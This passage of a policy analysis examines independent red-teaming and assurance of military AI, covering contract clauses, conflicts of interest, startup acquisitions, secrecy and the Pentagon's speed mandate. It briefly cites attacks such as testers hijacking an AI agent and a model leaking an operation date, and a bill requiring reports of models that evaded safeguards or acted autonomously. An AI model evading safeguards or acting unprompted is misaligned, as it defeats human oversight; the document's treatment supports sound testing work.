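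The firm could still ask for a clause that lets it publish its general methods, and anything it found on the commercial model with its own resources, once the Army has had 60 days to check for protected information. The clause should also require the Army to explain each deletion in writing. If the Army insists on complete silence, the firm can decline the job, but it would have a weak claim in court if the Army then hired someone else. The D.C. Circuit majority treated Anthropic's refusal of a contract term as a business decision, not protected speech.

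Arguing about the clause in public would be riskier than the clause itself. In his memorandum, Michael counted Anthropic's statements to the press against the company. Lin held that the Constitution forbids this kind of retaliation, but the other court left the exclusion in place. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. An assurance firm could therefore keep quiet when a programme office ignores a serious finding, which is when the public would benefit most from hearing about it.

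### A right to stop a deployment

Suppose the firm finds that the Army's planning model reveals the date of an operation when given a simple prompt. The firm might want the right to stop the Army from using the model until someone fixes the flaw. Of the three terms, this right is the closest to the veto Hegseth objected to. The Army may have good reasons to continue, such as having no alternative during a battle, and the firm can't weigh them because it doesn't command the operation.

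A technical power to stop the model would be worse. A blocking monitor is acceptable if Army staff write its rules and can turn it off. If only the firm can control it, the firm can stop the Army from using its own system, and the majority's reading would easily cover this. The firm could create such a power by accident, because many commercial products stop working when a licence expires, even on an air-gapped network. The firm should give the Army a licence key that doesn't expire, or one that the Army can renew itself, and settle any payment dispute separately.

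A duty on the Army to respond to the firm's findings would serve the firm better than a right to stop the model. The contract could require the Army to send every finding above an agreed severity to the authorising official within 24 hours. The official would then have to suspend the model, restrict it, or accept the risk in writing. The firm could also keep the right to withdraw its assurance, so that nobody could say the model had passed the firm's tests. If the official kept the model running, a named person would have signed for the decision, and the firm's warning would be in the authorisation file.

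## Independence, secrecy and speed in commercial assurance of military AI

A warning in the authorisation file helps only if the firm is willing to write it. The Army programme office that pays for the test wants the model in service on time, and the company that built the model may be the firm's largest commercial customer. If the report is classified, outside experts can't tell whether the firm softened its findings to please either of them. A tight deadline can also prevent the firm from finding a flaw in the first place.

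### Who pays the tester

Some of the best evidence that payment affects auditors' findings comes from pollution inspections. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

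The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money and how much from the fear of a second measurement. Leniency is probably easier to hide in red teaming, because a chimney reading is much easier to check than how hard a team attacked a model.

The example firm would be in the factory auditor's position if the model's developer paid it, and it is in a milder version of that position when the Army pays. The programme office doesn't own the model, but a serious flaw could make the office miss its schedule, and the office decides whether to hire the firm again.

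### The rules on conflicts of interest

US procurement rules call this kind of problem an organisational conflict of interest. Under the long-standing rules in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contracting officer must look for significant conflicts before awarding a contract, and avoid, neutralise or mitigate them. GAO, which hears complaints from losing bidders, sorts the conflicts into three types:

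| Type | How it could arise for the example firm | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired objectivity | It tests a model built by its parent company | Another company does that part of the work |
| Biased ground rules | It helps the Army write the requirements for a red-teaming tool and then bids to supply one | It stays out of the competition |
| Unequal access to information | It learns a rival's designs while testing the rival's product | It separates its testers from its sales and product teams |

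Impaired objectivity remains even if a company's testers never speak to its sales staff, because the company as a whole still gains from a good result.

A stricter law, 10 U.S.C. 4171, covers operational tests of major weapons programmes. A contractor that helped develop, produce or test a system generally can't help set the criteria for evaluating it. Companies are exempt if their only role was testing the system for the government. The example firm could lose that exemption if it had also red-teamed the system for its developer. Most purchases of commercial AI models don't count as major weapons programmes, so this law will rarely apply to them.

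The ordinary conflict rules also have gaps. Other transaction agreements are exempt from them, so DIU has to write conflict terms into a prototype agreement if it wants any. The rules also give little guidance on minority investors. HiddenLayer's backers in 2023 included the venture arms of Microsoft, IBM and Booz Allen Hamilton, and Microsoft now supplies AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. A customer who wants HiddenLayer to test a Microsoft product should know about the investment, although nothing suggests that HiddenLayer has favoured Microsoft.

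The rules' wording may also change. A 2022 law required regulators to update them, and the regulators proposed new text in January 2025. The government has since been rewriting its acquisition rules more broadly. The example firm should follow the clause in its own solicitation and disclose any investor or customer that gains from the result, even if nobody asks.

Scale AI, which won the Pentagon's 2024 contract to build tests for language models, shows how quickly a tester's ties to developers can change. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models and offers them to US defence agencies, agreed to buy 49% of Scale for more than $14 billion and hired Scale's chief executive. News reports soon said that Google, a very large customer, planned to leave, apparently because it worried that Scale's work could reveal Google's plans to a competitor. A developer that won't share information with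 a tester will get a shallower test, so the Pentagon could get less evidence even if the tester stays honest.

### Startups bought by larger vendors

Larger companies bought several of the best-known AI security startups between 2024 and 2026:

| Startup | Buyer | Announced | Buyer's main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | Networking |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | Cybersecurity |
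| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | Application delivery and security |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | Cybersecurity |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | AI models |

Most of these buyers don't sell frontier models, so they gain little when a model passes a test. They are likely to be biased toward finding problems, because a vendor that sells both a red-teaming tool and a filter earns more when the tool finds problems that the filter fixes. The Army can guard against this by having a second vendor attack the filter.

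OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is harder to reconcile with independent testing, because Promptfoo makes software for red-teaming language models and OpenAI supplies a language model to the Pentagon. Better internal testing would be good for everyone who uses ChatGPT. The Army can inspect and run Promptfoo's open-source tools itself, but it shouldn't accept a test that OpenAI runs with them as independent evidence about ChatGPT.

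Selling the company does solve a real problem for a startup, which is the cost of accreditation. The Small Business Administration estimates that securing a weak network can cost up to $594,000, and two engineers working on a network authorisation for 18 months cost another $600,000. Together that is about $1.2 million, almost a quarter of the example firm's annual payroll. A large security vendor usually has cleared staff and an approved network already. F5 paid $180 million for CalypsoAI, the startup that joined Noblis's team on the Pentagon's testing agreement, so accreditation would be a small extra cost for a buyer of that size.

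Selling to a security vendor would be a reasonable trade for the example firm, but selling to a model developer would end its usefulness as an outside tester of that developer's models. The Army should protect itself in either case. Its contract could require the firm to give notice before a sale closes and to leave its test records with the Army. The contract could also let the Army end the work without penalty. If the buyer were foreign, as Check Point is, DCSA would also have to review the ownership before the firm could continue its classified work.

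### What a firm may publish

An assurance firm earns its reputation largely by publishing attacks, benchmarks and methods that other experts can check. Defence contracts limit what it can publish even when nothing is classified. If a contract includes the Pentagon's standard disclosure clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, the firm may not release any unclassified information about the contract without the contracting officer's written approval. The main exceptions are information that is already public and results from work that the Pentagon has agreed in writing to treat as fundamental research.

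The company must ask permission at least ten business days before it wants to publish, and the clause doesn't oblige the officer to agree. The example firm could seek fundamental-research status for general work on how language models fail, but a test of one Army system would probably not qualify.

Publishing only some test results can mislead the public more than publishing none. Suppose a firm tests 20 military models and finds serious flaws in ten. If the Army lets it publish eight of the ten clean results and two of the ten bad ones, the public will see an 80% pass rate when the true rate is 50%. A yearly total covering all 20 tests would be less misleading than those ten detailed reports, and it would reveal much less about any single system.

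Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, found a partial solution in 2025. Government experts who had tested Claude gave the company a list of risk indicators that its staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary ones, and reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. Other developers could copy the general method, but outsiders couldn't check the indicators or repeat the test.

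Secrecy matters most when a programme office ignores a serious finding. Federal law protects defence contractors' employees from reprisals for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. It doesn't protect employees who leak to a newspaper, and classified details may go only to people cleared to receive them. In its summary of the 2027 defence bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to examine the Pentagon's use of non-disclosure agreements and its whistleblower protections, so at least some senators doubt that these arrangements work well.

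### Researchers for and against defence work

Staff at AI companies have objected to military work for years. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, then dropped that promise in February 2025. A year later, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees publicly supported Anthropic's two limits on military use. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over the company's Pentagon agreement, saying that surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy had needed more deliberation.

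Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued in 2025 that AI developers were replacing the measurable risk thresholds of older safety-critical industries with looser standards. A red-teaming firm could make this worse if officials trusted a model because of the firm's reputation, even though the model would fail an older, stricter test.

Other researchers think that democracies need capable military AI and that careful people should help build and test it. Amodei held this view even while refusing the Pentagon's terms. The argument is stronger for testers than for developers, because the Army will probably use some model whether or not a good red team attacks it first.

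The two groups disagree mainly about whether findings change decisions. The firm could gather evidence by asking the Army for an annual count of serious findings, divided into those it fixed, those that led it to restrict a model and those it accepted without changing anything. If 19 out of 20 were in the last group, the firm's engineers would have good reason to think that their work rarely changed decisions.

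### The order to move faster

In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Hegseth told senior leaders that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He ordered CDAO to arrange for the latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. His list of "blockers" to eliminate included authorisations to operate, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring.

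A Barrier Removal Board can now waive any requirement that isn't in statute and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. CDAO must report on how fast the main projects deploy AI, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. The unclassified memorandum does not require a similar count of errors or failed tests. A model that officers used constantly and trusted too much would score well on usage, at least until its mistakes affected a mission.

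The board could waive the requirements in the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI, because the manual is policy. It can't waive the duty to test major weapons programmes, because that duty is in statute, as are the AI security and assessment frameworks that Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act. But Congress left most of the content of those frameworks to the Pentagon. Lee, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, expect it to favour speed and fewer constraints on use in both.

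The change will also affect what suppliers compete on. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* tells contractors to expect to be judged on how often they update their models and on performance in use, but also to face strict cybersecurity standards. An assurance test that takes three months would be hard to fit into this system, however good the evidence it produces.

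Thirty days is enough for some tests, such as checking how a new model responds to hostile prompts, but not for a proper comparison of officers working with and without AI. Software can send the model 3,000 hostile prompts in an afternoon, and an officer can read a useful sample of the answers in a week. The comparison can need about 580 exercises, so the Army would have to complete about 28 on each of the month's 21 or so working days.

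### The smaller testing office and Khlaaf's criticism

The Pentagon had already cut its own capacity to check such tests. In May 2025, Hegseth reduced the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Assurance companies thereby lost a customer with less stake in a favourable result than a programme office has.

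Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said that the cut "speaks for itself". After the Pentagon awarded contracts to four AI companies in 2025, she argued that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the Pentagon had allowed. She also thought published evaluations suggested that the models would fail the usual thresholds for critical military work. She accepted that some experimental projects might not need such checks, but thought these contracts did, because the Pentagon intended to use the models for important national security problems.

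Khlaaf also pointed out that xAI's Grok praised Hitler after its developers changed its standing instructions. She took this as proof that a company or an enemy could push a model towards a particular view. The danger is smaller for a copy on a classified network, because the developer can't reach it, but it returns with every new version, and the 30-day rule makes those frequent.

Her statement includes no error rates or testing times, so it is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. The judgement is still reasonable, because the Pentagon had not published evidence that the four models met a military safety threshold, and the company or office that wants to deploy a model should have to supply that evidence.

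### Does delay cost lives?

Pentagon officials reply that waiting is dangerous too. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth said that officials now treat barriers to testing and authorisation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". If an enemy's staff can plan an attack in an hour and an American staff needs a day, soldiers may die as a result.

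Marines in Iraq urgently asked for mine-resistant vehicles in February 2005, but the Pentagon didn't buy them in large numbers until 2007. In the meantime, roadside bombs killed many soldiers in less protected vehicles. The Pentagon's inspector general later criticised how the Marine Corps had handled the request. Slow procurement decisions, rather than testing, caused most of that delay. In 2015 GAO found that the Pentagon's operational testing office had caused few significant disputes and limited increases in cost and schedule. But that study was about weapons, and a delay that hardly matters to a ten-year aircraft programme could last longer than an AI model that its developer replaces every month.

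Automation that fails in combat can also kill people. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. British investigators attributed the Tornado's loss partly to the system's overly broad criteria for recognising an enemy missile. The US Army had tested Patriot for years, so the case supports more realistic testing rather than just more of it.

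The right amount of testing depends on numbers that are in neither Hegseth's memorandum nor Khlaaf's statement. Suppose an Army staff produces 200 plans a month, the current model introduces a serious error into 2% of them, and a new model would halve that rate. Each month of delay then leads to two extra errors. Suppose also that the new model has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden flaw that would cause 40 errors before anyone noticed, and that a month of testing would catch half of such flaws. Testing would prevent 0.1 × 40 × 0.5 = 2 errors on average, the same number that the delay would add. The Army should test first if hidden flaws were twice as likely, and deploy at once if they were half as likely.

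In this example, a delay deprives officers only of the new model's advantages over the old one, which they can keep using in the meantime. Speed therefore matters most when soldiers have no comparable tool, and least for a routine monthly update. The Army could release an update immediately for summarising maintenance records but wait until the tests are finished before using it to plan attacks.

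### The Senate bill on frontier models

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026, would make large AI suppliers tell the Pentagon more about their models. Vincent reports that the defence secretary would have 180 days to issue the regulations. Suppliers would have to describe their security measures, disclose who can access their model weights, and report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions. These requirements would be binding, as would the 72-hour and seven-day reporting deadlines and the 90-day certifications, but the bill's security guidance would be voluntary.

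The bill's $100 million threshold would cover more companies if officials counted a contract's ceiling rather than the money spent. A small red-teaming firm would fall far below the threshold either way, even though its list of working attacks might interest a spy as much as a model's weights would.

Gillibrand wants to use the Pentagon's buying power to introduce guardrails before Congress passes wider AI laws. Banks is more concerned with espionage, and Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* reports that he is particularly worried about Chinese nationals. These aims overlap in the reporting rules but could conflict in the guidance. If companies responded to the guidance by keeping foreign researchers away from sensitive models, they could lose some of the people best able to find the failures that Gillibrand wants reported.

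Congress was already considering similar text. Gillibrand's earlier bill, described in PolicyRisk's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), included the same two reporting deadlines, along with strict testing and limits on autonomous weapons. Section 1634 of the Senate committee's version of the annual defence act, listed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), covered insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026) says the committee's bill would require notice of attempts to steal or compromise AI models the Pentagon uses.

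A less strict House amendment, offered by Representative Ronny Jackson, would give AI contractors guidance on vetting, access and monitoring but state that they need not follow any of it (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment had no $100 million threshold, so it could have covered the example firm. The House also considered a Pentagon programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee.

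The Senate failed to take up its committee's bill in July, when a procedural motion got 50 of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on both, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the chambers had not settled everything. Negotiators often change or drop committee provisions, so suppliers shouldn't treat section 1634 as law. The October bill does not appear to have advanced on its own.

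Other parts of the defence bills deal with testing more directly. The Senate committee wanted to put the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into statute, with requirements for testing and a central store of incident reports. If the final act did this, the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive those requirements. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) also lists a House provision for rapid deployment of AI, so Congress wants speed as well. The negotiated text in the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a section on deputy directors for the operational testing office and on the availability of its annual reports, which could make the smaller office's work easier for outsiders to follow.

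### Which safeguards would help

| Safeguard | Independence | Secrecy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A testing budget outside the programme office | The office can't punish a tester for bad news | No effect | Testers can prepare before a model's release |
| Tests run by government staff | Removes the vendor's interest but not the government's wish to deploy | The public may still learn nothing | Slow if the government lacks testers |
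| Required disclosure of flaws to the developer | Little effect | The developer can fix the flaw, but outsiders can't judge the test | The next version may include the fix |
| Testing duties in statute | The office can't skip a test it expects to fail | Depends on whether the law requires public reports | The board can't waive them |

Government-run tests would stop a vendor from grading its own parent company's model, but an official under orders to deploy within 30 days also has an interest in the result. The tests would work best if the testers reported to someone outside that official's chain of command. Much of the value of the office Hegseth cut came from this independence.

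Disclosing a flaw to the developer can get it fixed quickly. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that government testers had combined two weaknesses to take control of its ChatGPT agent about half the time, and that the company fixed them within one business day. For a flaw found on a classified network, someone would first have to approve a description that the developer's staff could read. The Army should also withhold some attacks for the retest, or the developer could train the next version to resist little beyond the prompts it had been shown.

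The Senate bill would do only half of this. As Vincent describes it, suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon about flaws they find, but the Pentagon wouldn't have to tell suppliers about flaws its own testers find. Requiring the Pentagon to do so, with an exception for findings the Army can't safely release, would cost little and would also help the hospitals and banks that use the same models.

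A separate testing budget would do the most to make testers independent, and the Pentagon could create one without waiting for the bill. Setting aside 1% of the $800 million combined ceiling of the 2025 contracts would provide $8 million for testers whom the programme offices neither choose nor pay. That would cover the example firm's payroll for more than a year and a half, or pay several smaller firms to test the same models and check one another's results.
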